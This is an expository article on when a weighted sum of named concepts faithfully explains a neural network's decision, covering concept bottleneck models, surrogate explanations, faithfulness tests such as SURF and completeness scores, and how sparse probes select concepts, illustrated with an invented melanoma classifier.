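# When a weighted sum of named concepts faithfully explains a model's decision

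## What a weighted sum of concepts says about a decision

An additive concept decomposition expresses a model's decision score as a constant plus a contribution from each of several named concepts. For example, a program that judges photographs of skin lesions might return "probably melanoma" and break the score behind that verdict into a constant, plus 1.5 for the lesion's asymmetry and 1.8 for its irregular border. Researchers build such sums for image classifiers and language models because a person can check a handful of named reasons but not the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network.

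Dermatologists do something similar by hand. *A Comparison of Skin Lesions’ Diagnoses* (Mevorach, Farcomeni and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, the 7-point checklist. It gives 2 points for each of three major signs (an atypical pigment network, grey-blue areas, an atypical vascular pattern) and 1 point for each of four minor ones, such as radial streaks. A total of 3 or more suggests melanoma. The points are the real reason for the total, since the doctor got it by adding them. But a doctor might decide at a glance and fill in the checklist afterwards. The points could then still give the right diagnosis, and even persuade a colleague, without having played any part in the decision. A weighted sum offered as an explanation of a neural network's decision may likewise have played no part in it.

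### Activations, detectors and scores

For every input, a neural network computes successive layers of numbers called activations. A classifier's last layer combines them into a logit, a score that can be any real number. When there are two possible answers, the function 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 means even odds.

A model's activations aren't labeled with concepts, so explaining a decision in terms of a concept such as asymmetry requires a concept detector. This is a function that gives each input a number, called the concept score, meant to measure how strongly the concept is present.

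One kind of detector is a probe, a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict something from a network's activations without changing the network, for instance whether experts called the lesion asymmetric. A sparse probe may use only a few features or concepts. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns, without expert labels, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People name the features afterwards, typically by looking at the inputs that activate them. A concept bottleneck model, or CBM, is built to predict named concepts first and then predict the label from those predictions.

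Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, points out that a sparse encoder and a concept bottleneck compute their concepts by the same operation, multiplication by a matrix of weights. The designer of a bottleneck trains it with human concept labels from the start, while the user of a sparse encoder assigns meaning to its concepts later. Barbiero also notes that most interpretability work uses a simple linear model to make predictions from the concepts, which is why weighted sums are so common in this field.

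Even good detectors make mistakes, so concept scores contain some error before any weight multiplies them. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) includes a network with one output for each of seven dermoscopic signs, much like those on the checklist. Its training labels ran from 0 to 1. For example, a pigment network counted as 0 when absent, 0.5 when typical and 1 when atypical. The detector's mean AUC on test images was 0.849. Roughly, this means that given one image with a sign and one without, it gave the higher score to the image with the sign about 85 percent of the time.

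### The formula, and an invented lesion

With k concepts, the decomposition is

logit = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Here b is the constant, cᵢ is the score of concept i, and wᵢ is its weight. The product wᵢcᵢ is the concept's contribution. Take an invented lesion classifier with a constant of −2 and three concepts:

| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
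| Irregular border | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Ruler in the picture | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The logit is −2 + 1.5 + 1.8 + 0 = 1.3, and the probability of melanoma is about 0.79.

A concept's weight is different from its contribution. The ruler has a positive weight but contributes nothing here, because this picture has no ruler. If it had one, with a score of 1, the logit would rise to 1.8 and the probability to about 0.86. Contributions add up only on the logit scale. Setting the border score to zero lowers the probability by 0.41, and setting the asymmetry score to zero lowers it by 0.34, but setting both to zero lowers it by 0.67 rather than 0.75.

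The example includes a ruler because real classifiers do pick up on such features, even though a ruler is not evidence of cancer. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a search through the components of a melanoma-detection network that found a neuron responding to measurement scale bars. The network relied on this neuron slightly more for "melanoma" than for "other". An explanation that gave the ruler a positive weight would expose a flaw in the network, but it would be a good explanation because it would reflect what the network used.

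Published sums can be added correctly and still look much odder than the invented one. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) prints several for skin images. In one, a prediction of melanoma rests mainly on "cancer" (+1.17) and "redness erythema" (+0.75), which is close to circular. Another melanoma prediction rests on "magnesium" (+0.05) and "ted" (+0.03), with the other 4,094 concepts contributing zero.

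### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it for a single input, as the extent to which the explanation accurately reflects the model's behavior on that input, and notes that existing measures can disagree about the same explanation. Faithfulness differs from plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output. For example, a dermatologist would find "asymmetry, plus 1.5" plausible whether or not asymmetry affected the model's verdict, and would find "magnesium" implausible even if the number beside it were exactly right.

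An unfaithful explanation harms the people who act on it. Shanklin and colleagues describe a clinician who relies on a diagnosis for the wrong reasons and a developer who looks for a bug in the wrong place. They also discuss lenders in the United States, who must by law tell rejected loan applicants the principal reasons for the decision.

### When the sum is the decision

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM) whose final step is linear, the model computes its logit as the weighted sum, so the arithmetic is exact and the explanation can be wrong only about what the terms mean.

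*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name, but the idea was older. The paper cites systems from 2009 for recognizing faces and animals, which end-to-end networks had since overtaken in accuracy. The researchers took an ordinary network, resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and added a training penalty that pushed each unit towards the human label for its concept. They tried this on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing color, and on knee x-rays with 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9 percent of the birds, compared with 17.5 percent for a standard network of the same shape, but did slightly better than the standard network on the x-rays.

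A concept bottleneck model does not always compute a weighted sum of its concepts. The bird model did, because a single linear layer connected its attributes to species. The knee model used a small three-layer network to turn concepts into an arthritis grade, so no fixed list of weights describes what it did.

Bottlenecks also made it easy to intervene, which means changing a concept score or an internal feature and observing what the model then does. In the invented classifier, we can calculate in advance that lowering the border score from 0.9 to 0 reduces the logit by exactly 1.8. Koh and colleagues replaced the x-ray model's scores for just two concepts with the true values, and its typical error on a scale from 0 to 3 dropped from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They noted that this changes a number in the model, not the patient. In their example, swelling may be an excellent predictor of arthritis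 without causing it, so a model can properly give it a large weight even if removing the swelling would not change the arthritis.

A concept's score can still fail to measure what its name describes. When Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model with too much emphasis on the grade and too little on the concepts, its concept scores drifted away from the true values, and replacing them with the true values made the predictions slightly worse. The unit named "bone spurs" was encoding other information, either in addition to bone spurs or instead of them.

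*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal from semantic faithfulness. It presents Steerling-8B, a language model whose logits are an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts, and a residual that covers whatever is left. An explanation is causally faithful if the contributions correctly predict what happens when somebody changes a concept variable. To be semantically faithful, it must also describe the variable accurately, and the concepts must account for enough of the prediction. In the paper's example, a variable labeled "sports" also encodes gender, so its contribution is correct but its label is incomplete. The paper also warns that the residual can account for most of the prediction, which makes the sum nearly useless as an explanation even though it is exact.

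### When the sum stands in for something else

More often, someone wants to explain a network that is already trained. They find concept scores in its activations, fit weights, and present the weighted sum beside the network's output. The sum is then a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network, which computes its decision some other way. The arithmetic can therefore also be wrong. The sum may be 1.3 when the network's logit is 2.4, or both may be 1.3 even though the network computes its value differently. *FaCT* (2025) notes that when a method decomposes activations after training, the network does not directly use the extracted concepts to predict, so their importance has to be approximated.

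Probes' concept scores also tend to be less accurate. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on a standard bird classifier, the probes got about 9 percent of the attributes wrong, against 3 percent for the bottleneck model. They also noted that even with an accurate probe, it is unclear how to alter the activations in a way that changes only that concept, which makes it hard to test whether the concept affects the prediction.

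Some methods can fall on either side, depending on which model makes the decision. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) describes a post-hoc CBM as keeping a trained network's feature extractor frozen and learning a concept layer and a new final classifier on top. If that classifier is linear and a hospital runs the new model, the weighted sum is the decision. The same sum is a surrogate if the hospital keeps using the old classifier and shows doctors the new model's sum as an explanation.

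### The probe, the model and the true label

It also matters what a sum is meant to explain. A probe's output, the model's output and the true label often agree, but a sum that explains one of them may not explain the other two.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and wrote its output as a sum over SAE features. If wᵀh is the probe's output for activations h, then approximately

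wᵀh ≈ f₁(wᵀd₁) + f₂(wᵀd₂) + …

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. This is a perfectly sensible decomposition of the probe. Removing features that ranked high for the probe but not for the model shifted the probe's output, yet it flipped the model's True/False answer on only 6 percent of statements. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) has a blunt name, "dead weight", for a direction that gets a large weight from a probe while having almost no effect on the network's output.

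Similarly, a concept can predict the label even though the model doesn't use it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenters pasted a synthetic microscope artifact into some of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion collection. One model was trained on images without the artifact, so it cannot have learned to use it. But the artifact is a good predictor of melanoma in the altered collection, so a sum fitted to the labels would give it a large weight, even though the right weight for that model is zero.

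Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found simple surrogates that closely tracked a regression network's outputs but missed the predictive gains that set the network apart from simpler models. Several predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Predicting the data poorly isn't a flaw in an account of the network, but anyone using the account to learn about melanoma should be careful.

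### What a faithful sum has to get right

For the claim "the model decided this because of these concepts, in these amounts", six conditions matter.

1. The sum reproduces the decision. A loan applicant whose listed reasons add up to "approve" has learned nothing about the refusal.
2. The weights reflect influence, so that changing a score moves the model's logit by the amount the weight implies. A developer with time to fix one problem will otherwise pick the wrong one.
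3. The model uses the concepts. If it does not, a clinic may ban rulers from its photographs and find that the classifier behaves exactly as before.
4. The effects of the concepts add. If asymmetry matters only when the border is irregular (an interaction effect), a single figure for asymmetry will mislead the doctor about some patients.
5. The scores carry only what the names say. Where there is concept leakage, a doctor who corrects the border score also changes, unawares, whatever else that score was carrying.
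6. The names are right. People act on the word and not on the number, so a mislabeled concept sends them to examine the wrong feature of the lesion.

A CBM with a linear final step meets the first four automatically, as long as "concept" means the score inside the model, not the thing in the photograph. Its users still have to check the scores and the names, while users of a surrogate have to check everything. Madsen and colleagues sensibly add that tests by intervention should keep changes within what the model's training prepared it for, since its response to a very unnatural score may reveal little about its normal behavior.

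Schmalwasser and colleagues got competitive accuracy from post-hoc CBMs whose "concepts" were random directions, so high task accuracy cannot replace any item on the list.

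## How to measure whether the sum reproduces the decision

Researchers who offer a weighted sum as a surrogate for an existing network have to check that the two agree. They compare the sum's output with the network's, train a decoder to recover the decision from the concept scores, or remove concepts and measure how much the output changes. These tests can produce opposite results for the same explanation, and some versions give top scores to an explanation with random weights.

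### Comparing the outputs

To compare outputs, a researcher runs the network on test images, computes the weighted sum of concept scores for each image, and measures how far it is from the network's logit. Suppose the invented lesion classifier's sum of 1.3 now stands in for a network whose logit is 2.4. The logits differ by 1.1, and the probabilities of melanoma, 0.79 and 0.92, differ by 0.13. Both give a verdict of melanoma, so a researcher who counted only matching verdicts would find no error. But a clinic that treats every lesion above 0.9 as urgent would treat this one as urgent if it used the network's probability, and not if it used the sum's.

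Comparing accuracy is an even weaker test, because two classifiers that each label 90 percent of lesions correctly can disagree on up to 20 percent of them.

Some researchers compare activations instead of outputs. ICE and CRAFT, two methods for finding concepts in image classifiers, approximate a network's activations as combinations of a few patterns, which serve as the concepts. The size of the error in these rebuilt activations is an unreliable guide to how much the predictions will change, because the classifier's weights can magnify a small error in one direction and cancel a large error in another. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on predictions using images that a network had classified perfectly. With CRAFT's rebuilt activations, the network recognized only 40 percent of the trains. For one breed of dog, ICE and CRAFT preserved the top answer but shifted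 the other probabilities considerably.

Bhusal and colleagues' own method, FACE, adds a penalty for changing the network's predictions. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, FACE reconstructed the network's activations less accurately than ICE (a mean squared error of 0.497 against 0.296) but matched its predictions more closely. The KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match, was 0.220 for FACE and 0.359 for ICE. Even 0.220 is not very reassuring, because under Pinsker's inequality, which the paper uses to justify its penalty, up to a third of the probability could still be assigned to different classes than in the original predictions.

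### Completeness scores

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, started from a different worry. A method might find ten concepts that all affect the output and still leave most of the decision unexplained. They therefore proposed a score for the whole set:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance accuracy) / (network's accuracy − chance accuracy)

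The accuracy from concepts was measured by training a decoder, a small network with 500 hidden units, to turn concept scores back into activations, which were then fed to the remaining layers of the original network. If guessing is right 50 percent of the time, the original network 90 percent and the decoded version 80 percent, completeness is (80 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 0.75. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users who get a low score should label further concepts that might matter to the model.

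A high score is harder to interpret. Both accuracies in the formula refer to the true labels, so a decoded version that makes different mistakes from the network's can still score 1. A variant replaces the true label with the network's own prediction. For one yes/no concept and a yes/no prediction, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) showed that the main term of the score reduces to

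½ + ½ × (|m₁| × P₁ + |m₀| × P₀)

Here P₁ and P₀ are the shares of images with and without the concept, and m₁ and m₀ are the network's average predictions in those two groups, counting melanoma as +1 and anything else as −1. Suppose 40 percent of lesions are asymmetric, and the network predicts melanoma for 90 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Then m₁ is 0.8, m₀ is −0.6, and the result is 0.84, meaning that someone who knew only whether a lesion was asymmetric could guess the network's prediction correctly 84 percent of the time. Because the formula uses absolute values, a concept that counts against melanoma can score as well as one that counts for it.

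The more serious problem is that the decoder can combine concepts in ways that no weighted sum can. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a separate fair coin toss decides whether each of m concepts is present, and the model answers "yes" when an odd number are present. Without all m concepts, one can only guess the answer, so completeness is 0 until the last concept is included, when it rises to 1. Yet for two or more concepts, the best-fitting weighted sum gives every concept a weight of zero, because no single concept makes "yes" more likely. A perfect completeness score therefore shows that the concepts contain the information needed for the decision, but not that adding them up gives the decision.

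The same paper introduced ConceptSHAP, which divides the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Each concept gets the average amount by which it raises the score, taken over every order in which the concepts could join the set. Suppose asymmetry alone scores 0.5, border alone 0.3, and the two together 0.9. Asymmetry adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.55. Border's share is 0.35, and the shares add up to 0.9. This total measures accuracy over many images, so the shares do not add up to the logit for one lesion and are not contributions to it.

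### Removing and keeping concepts

A deletion test starts from a ranking of concepts by importance. The researcher removes the top concept, then the top two, and so on, and records how the output changes. If the ranking reflects what the network relies on, performance should fall quickly. In a retention test, the researcher keeps the top few concepts, removes the rest, and checks whether the decision stays the same. Bhusal and colleagues pair a deletion test with an insertion test, which starts from a blank set of activations and adds concepts back one by one.

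Nobody has a clean way to remove a concept, so removal is a less direct test of what the network uses than it sounds. Researchers have painted over the relevant pixels in grey, filled them in with generated background, set some of the network's weights to zero, and set concept scores to zero. If the concept is the lesion's asymmetry, painting over half the lesion also changes its border and adds a grey patch. Setting the score to zero works if zero means "symmetric". But if the score is a projection onto a direction in the activations, an ordinary symmetric lesion might score 3, and zero would be an extreme value.

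A second objection to deletion, from Kumar and Ahuja's *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), is that edited images and activations may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and a network can behave unpredictably on such inputs. A large drop in accuracy may then mean that the concept was important, or only that the edit damaged the input. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which researchers fooled explanation methods that relied on unrealistic inputs by changing how a model behaved on those inputs, which hid its dependence on undesirable features. Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion too unreliable to use even as a point of comparison.

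Deletion experiments give some support to this view. *FaCT* reports that deleting a few concepts from an early layer made accuracy collapse, and treats this as a sign that its importance values were good. But the concepts responsible were active on every image, and the researchers suspect that they encode the average activation. Removing the average could ruin almost any network's accuracy, whatever the other concepts mean. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, the sudden collapse disappeared, although the paper's importance values still produced a steeper decline than the alternatives did.

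Deletion scores also depend on the task. FACE matched the network's predictions much more closely on a four-class set of face photographs than on ImageNet, with a KL divergence of 0.021 compared with 0.220. (Divergences from tasks with different numbers of classes aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.) But its deletion score was worse on the faces, at 0.635 compared with 0.891. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that with only four classes, removing a few concepts may not be enough to change the answer. If so, a low deletion score may reflect an easy task rather than a poor explanation.

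### Testing the sum that people see

Kumar and Ahuja prefer to compare outputs, but they limit how the surrogate can compute its output. A reader of an explanation sees concepts with scores and importance values, and has to work out the decision from them mentally. The surrogate should therefore be about as simple as that mental calculation and use everything in the explanation, including the importance values. The comparison should cover every class, not just the predicted one.

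The older tests don't do this. ICE's test rebuilds the activations and runs the original classifier on them, so it never uses the importance values. The test based on completeness doesn't use them either, and it trains a decoder with about a million parameters, which no reader could imitate.

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, multiplies and adds. For class i, it estimates the logit as

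ŷᵢ = aᵢ₁sᵢ₁ + aᵢ₂sᵢ₂ + … + aᵢₖsᵢₖ

where sᵢ₁ is the score of the first concept for that class and aᵢ₁ is its importance. This is the additive decomposition again, with importance values in the place of weights, and it has nothing to train. SURF then measures two errors:

- The logit error is the average absolute difference between the network's logits and the surrogate's, over all classes and test images.
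- The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images. It runs from 0 to 1, and equals the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two match.

Logit error and probability error each make up for a weakness in the other. Logits have no fixed scale, so an error of 2 may be large for one network and small for another, and averaging over 100 classes makes an error on the top class look small. Probability error is on a fixed scale, but a surrogate can keep it low by reproducing only a confident top prediction.

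A test of faithfulness is hard to check because there is no independent record of how faithful an explanation is. Kumar and Ahuja therefore built three explanations whose ranking they knew in advance. They made a perfect explanation from the final layer of an image classifier for 101 kinds of object. In that layer, a class's logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. They treated the direction of the weight vector as the class's only concept and its length as the concept's importance, so the surrogate had to match the network exactly. For the second explanation, they kept the concepts but replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. For the third, they made the concepts random as well. A sound test should give zero error for the first explanation, more for the second and the most for the third.

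| Test | Explanation | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | Perfect | 100% | 0 |
| SURF | Random importances | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| SURF | All random | 1.3% | 0.883 |
| ICE's test | Perfect | 100% | 0 |
| ICE's test | Random importances | 100% | 0 |
| ICE's test | All random | 3.3% | 0.882 |
| Trained decoder | Perfect | 9.0% | 0.865 |
| Trained decoder | Random importances | 9.0% | 0.865 |
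| Trained decoder | All random | 97.6% | 0.125 |

Only SURF ranked the explanations correctly. ICE's test necessarily gave random importances a perfect score. The trained decoder scored a completely random explanation better than a perfect one. Its average logit error on the random explanation was absurdly large, at 168, but its probability error was only 0.125, so a researcher who looked only at probabilities would have missed the problem.

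The 97.5 percent is the most useful number in the table because faithfulness is so often reported as agreement on the top class. With random importances, the surrogate still matched the network's top class nearly every time, but almost all of its probabilities were wrong. The random importances were probably much smaller than the real ones, since the surrogate's logit for the correct class was off by 83 percent on average. That class usually still had the highest logit, but only by a small margin, and the surrogate spread its probability thinly over all 101 classes. The explanation would have given a reader the correct answer with meaningless reasons for it.

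### How existing methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF on seven methods that discover concepts without human labels, allowing each of them five concepts per output. Besides ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and an SAE, they tested CDISCO, which finds directions by a standard matrix decomposition, and MCD and HU-MCD, which let a concept cover several directions at once. These are the results for the same 101-class network:

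| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |

The first four methods score almost the same on top class, but their probability errors range from 0.195 to 0.628. Even the best, the SAE, put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did about as badly as the all-random explanation (0.883), and CDISCO did worse. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful to the network.

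Results on other tasks were similar, though the methods ranked differently. On a network that predicts attributes of faces, MCD had a lower logit error than the SAE (2.83 against 3.16). On a network that estimates age, the SAE's sums differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, a substantial gap given that the network's own error was 5.14 years. Kumar and Ahuja also repeated the object test on an older network, VGG11, where the SAE's logit error fell to 0.47 but its probability error rose to 0.567. A sum can therefore be close on every logit and still reproduce the network's probabilities poorly.

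As concepts were added, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, before leveling off. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved, or got worse on at least one measure. The HU-MCD paper had used a deletion test to argue that HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD. By SURF's measures, this was true only when both methods used few concepts.

The errors arise partly because most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images that the network assigned to that class. Melanoma concepts found this way would capture nothing about benign moles, but SURF requires them to produce a sensible melanoma logit for a mole too. MCD divides the activations into named concepts and a remainder that it cannot show to users, and Kumar and Ahuja set the remainder to zero. Since they computed MCD's weights directly from the classifier, its error comes entirely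 from omitting the remainder's contribution.

The importance values in ICE and CRAFT were arguably never meant to be weights. ICE's measure how sensitive a class is to a concept, and CRAFT's measure how much of the variation in the output a concept accounts for. Part of their error may therefore come from adding up values that are not in the logit's units. But a wrong overall scale would not change the order of the classes, and ICE's order hardly matched the network's, with a rank correlation of 0.093 (1 is perfect agreement). And if the values cannot be added, nobody should present them as a sum. The ConceptSHAP result deserves more caution, because the test used a modified version of somebody else's code and kept only five of its 100 concepts for each class.

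### What a low error would leave open

SURF applies only to a network's final linear layer, where a weighted sum is easiest to find because the layer already computes one. The perfect explanation in the randomization check proves that an exact answer exists there, although its "concepts" are the classifier's own weights and have no human names. The benchmark thus shows that methods fail to find an additive explanation with a few presentable concepts, even though its form is known in advance. The path from earlier layers to the output isn't linear, and SURF in its current form cannot measure whether a weighted sum of concepts from those layers would reproduce the decision.

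SURF also reports averages, so an error of 0.195 could come from moderate errors on every image or severe errors on a fifth of them. A patient would want to know how large the error was on her own image. The calculation doesn't use the concept names, so replacing them with unrelated words would leave every score unchanged. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend pairing SURF with a separate check of whether people can interpret the concepts. A close match between outputs also doesn't prove that the network uses the concepts. Proving that requires intervening on the network itself.

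### Models that compute the sum

Some recent models avoid surrogate error by making the sum part of the decision. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, MM-CBM, built on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. MM-CBM gives every concept a score for the image and another for the name of each possible class. It multiplies the image score by the class-name score, which serves as the concept's weight, then scales the products and adds up the five largest to get the class's score.

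Shi and colleagues tested their model's explanations by keeping only the concepts that contributed most to each prediction. On CUB, the dataset of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used, keeping the top five gave 76.46 percent accuracy, exactly the same as the full model. This result was almost guaranteed, because the predicted class's score consists only of those five products. Keeping them leaves that score unchanged apart from scaling, while rival classes can only lose support.

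The random baselines are more informative:

| Concepts kept | Accuracy with top concepts | Accuracy with random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.36% | 19.21% |
| 2 | 62.28% | 38.91% |
| 3 | 72.59% | 57.24% |
| 5 | 76.46% | 75.04% |

Five random concepts did almost as well as the top five. Shi and colleagues explain that a prediction typically has only about ten candidate concepts, so a random five will include several of the important ones. The random concepts probably also did well because they were drawn only from those that already supported the prediction, and keeping such concepts while discarding the rest puts every other class at a disadvantage. The results for three concepts are better evidence that the ranking is meaningful, because the gap between top and random concepts is 15 points. Removing concepts also supports the ranking, since accuracy fell to 7.58 percent without the top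 three, compared with 27.24 percent without a random three.

*FaCT* makes the sum exact for a deep network, even when the concepts come from an early layer. It inserts an SAE into an image classifier, so that all later layers depend only on the SAE's features. It also uses B-cos layers, which make it possible to trace each feature's contribution through to the output. These contributions add up exactly to the logit. In one example, a feature for the color yellow supplies 4.3 percent of the logit for "school bus". Inserting the SAE lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percentage points. However, the sum explains the modified network rather than the original one.

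FaCT's weights change with every image, and this limits what its exactness can show. A B-cos layer computes an ordinary weighted sum and then multiplies it by a factor that depends on how closely the input lines up with the weights. In a simple case with two concepts,

output = (0.6c₁ + 0.8c₂) × |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the scores and the weights. If the scores are 3 and 4, they line up perfectly and the factor is 1. The output is 5, made up of contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Now set the second score to zero. The weighted sum falls to 1.8, but the alignment factor also falls, to 0.6, so the output is 1.08. It has dropped by 3.92, although the second concept's contribution was only 3.2. The original sum was exactly right about the total and wrong about what would happen without the concept.

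An exact sum leaves no gap between the surrogate and the model, so there is no error to measure. If the weights are fixed, as in the linear bottleneck, the sum also predicts how the output changes when a concept's score changes. That prediction needs a separate test when the weights depend on the input, because the change may also alter the weights.

A sum can reproduce a decision exactly even if its concepts are poorly named. *FaCT* acknowledges that some of its concepts are hard to interpret, and 38 volunteers who rated samples of them gave some low marks. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o examine 60 of MM-CBM's bird concepts. It judged that the highest-scoring images matched the concept's name in 66.67 percent of cases, compared with 30.83 percent for randomly chosen images. The names were clearly better than chance, but in a third of cases a reader could follow the arithmetic and still get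 the wrong reason for the decision.

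## How a sparse probe chooses its concepts and weights

When a network doesn't compute a weighted sum itself, someone has to choose the concepts and weights for one. An SAE may have a million features, far too many for a readable sum, so a sparse probe keeps a few and fits a weight to each. Both steps depend on correlations in a sample of inputs, so a probe can be accurate without using the concepts or weights that the network uses.

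### Selecting a few concepts

The lasso, a form of regression introduced in 1996, selects and fits at the same time. It finds the weights that minimize

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ|)

The part after the first plus sign is the L1 penalty, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. If the concept scores are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. With a reduction of 0.3, weights of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.2 become 1.2, 0.5 and 0, so the last concept drops out of the explanation. The remaining weights are now too small, so a researcher who wants to use them to predict the effect of changing a score should refit them without the penalty.

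With a very large dictionary, researchers often rank the features before fitting the probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this with SAE features from language models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They averaged each feature's activation separately over the training examples where the answer was yes and those where it was no, and kept the k features whose two averages differed most. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those features. They set k to 16 for probes that people could easily read and to 128 for better performance.

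Another common ranking uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the answer. This ranking can disagree with the one based on the gap in averages. A feature with large activations may have a large gap just because of its scale, which doesn't affect mutual information. Now suppose melanomas had middling scores on some feature, while benign moles scored either very low or very high. The feature would rank highly on mutual information, but the averages could be equal and the feature useless in a weighted sum.

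Both rankings judge features one at a time, so near-duplicates get similar ranks. If the two top features are "asymmetry" and "uneven shape", a probe with k = 2 cannot also include the border. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by choosing concepts in sequence. It fits the concepts chosen so far to the outputs of an existing classifier, then adds the candidate that best accounts for the remaining error. A near-copy of a chosen concept accounts for little of that error. The method needed roughly a tenth as many concepts as other methods that work without concept labels. It selects concepts using the classifier's outputs, as an explanation of that classifier requires, but trains the final weights on the true labels.

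### When two concepts are correlated

Suppose the asymmetry and border scores of the invented lesion classifier were always equal. Then 1.5 × asymmetry + 1.8 × border would give the same total as 3.3 × asymmetry, 3.3 × border, or any other split of 3.3 between the two. You couldn't tell which split was right from more data of the same kind. The L1 penalty wouldn't help either, because the sizes of the two weights add up to 3.3 whenever neither is negative.

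Real scores are rarely identical, but when they are close, chance variation in the sample determines which concept the lasso keeps. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved this for a simple case in which an outcome depends on a hidden quantity Z and, less strongly, on a visible feature. The researcher sees two copies of Z, each with a little independent noise. As the penalty falls from a level where every weight is zero, the lasso usually admits one of the copies first, and both are equally likely to be first. It then admits the visible feature before the other copy, because the first copy already explains almost everything the other could.

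Two hospitals could therefore fit sparse probes to the same network, using different patients, and get equally accurate probes with different explanations, one based on asymmetry and the other on the border. If the network uses only asymmetry, the border explanation is wrong, but no one could tell from the probe's accuracy. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) notes that the lasso may fail to distinguish an irrelevant variable from the relevant ones it correlates with.

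One remedy, called stability selection, is to refit the probe on many random halves of the data and keep the concepts it selects most often. This method underrates correlated concepts because the selections are divided among them. In Faletto and Bien's simulation of 200 observations with 100 features, ten features were close copies of one strong hidden signal, ten carried weaker signals, and 80 were noise. Different fits selected different copies, so each copy ranked below many of the weaker signals, even though any one copy would have been a better predictor. Faletto and Bien instead count how often the lasso selects any member of a correlated group. A concept explanation built this way would give one weight to "asymmetry or irregular border", a less specific label that the data can support.

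Grouping has its own risk, because concepts can be highly correlated without being interchangeable. *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) separates correlated features that can substitute for one another, where one is enough, from those that each add information and should all stay. To tell whether asymmetry and an irregular border are interchangeable in lesions, a sample needs enough lesions that have one without the other.

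The elastic net adds a penalty on the squares of the weights to the L1 penalty. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) explains that this tends to keep strongly correlated variables together, with similar weights. In the invented case, two weights of 1.65 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 3.3, so the elastic net would split the total evenly. The result is more stable than the lasso's, but it's no better as evidence about the network. If the network uses only asymmetry, an even split consistently gives both concepts the wrong weight.

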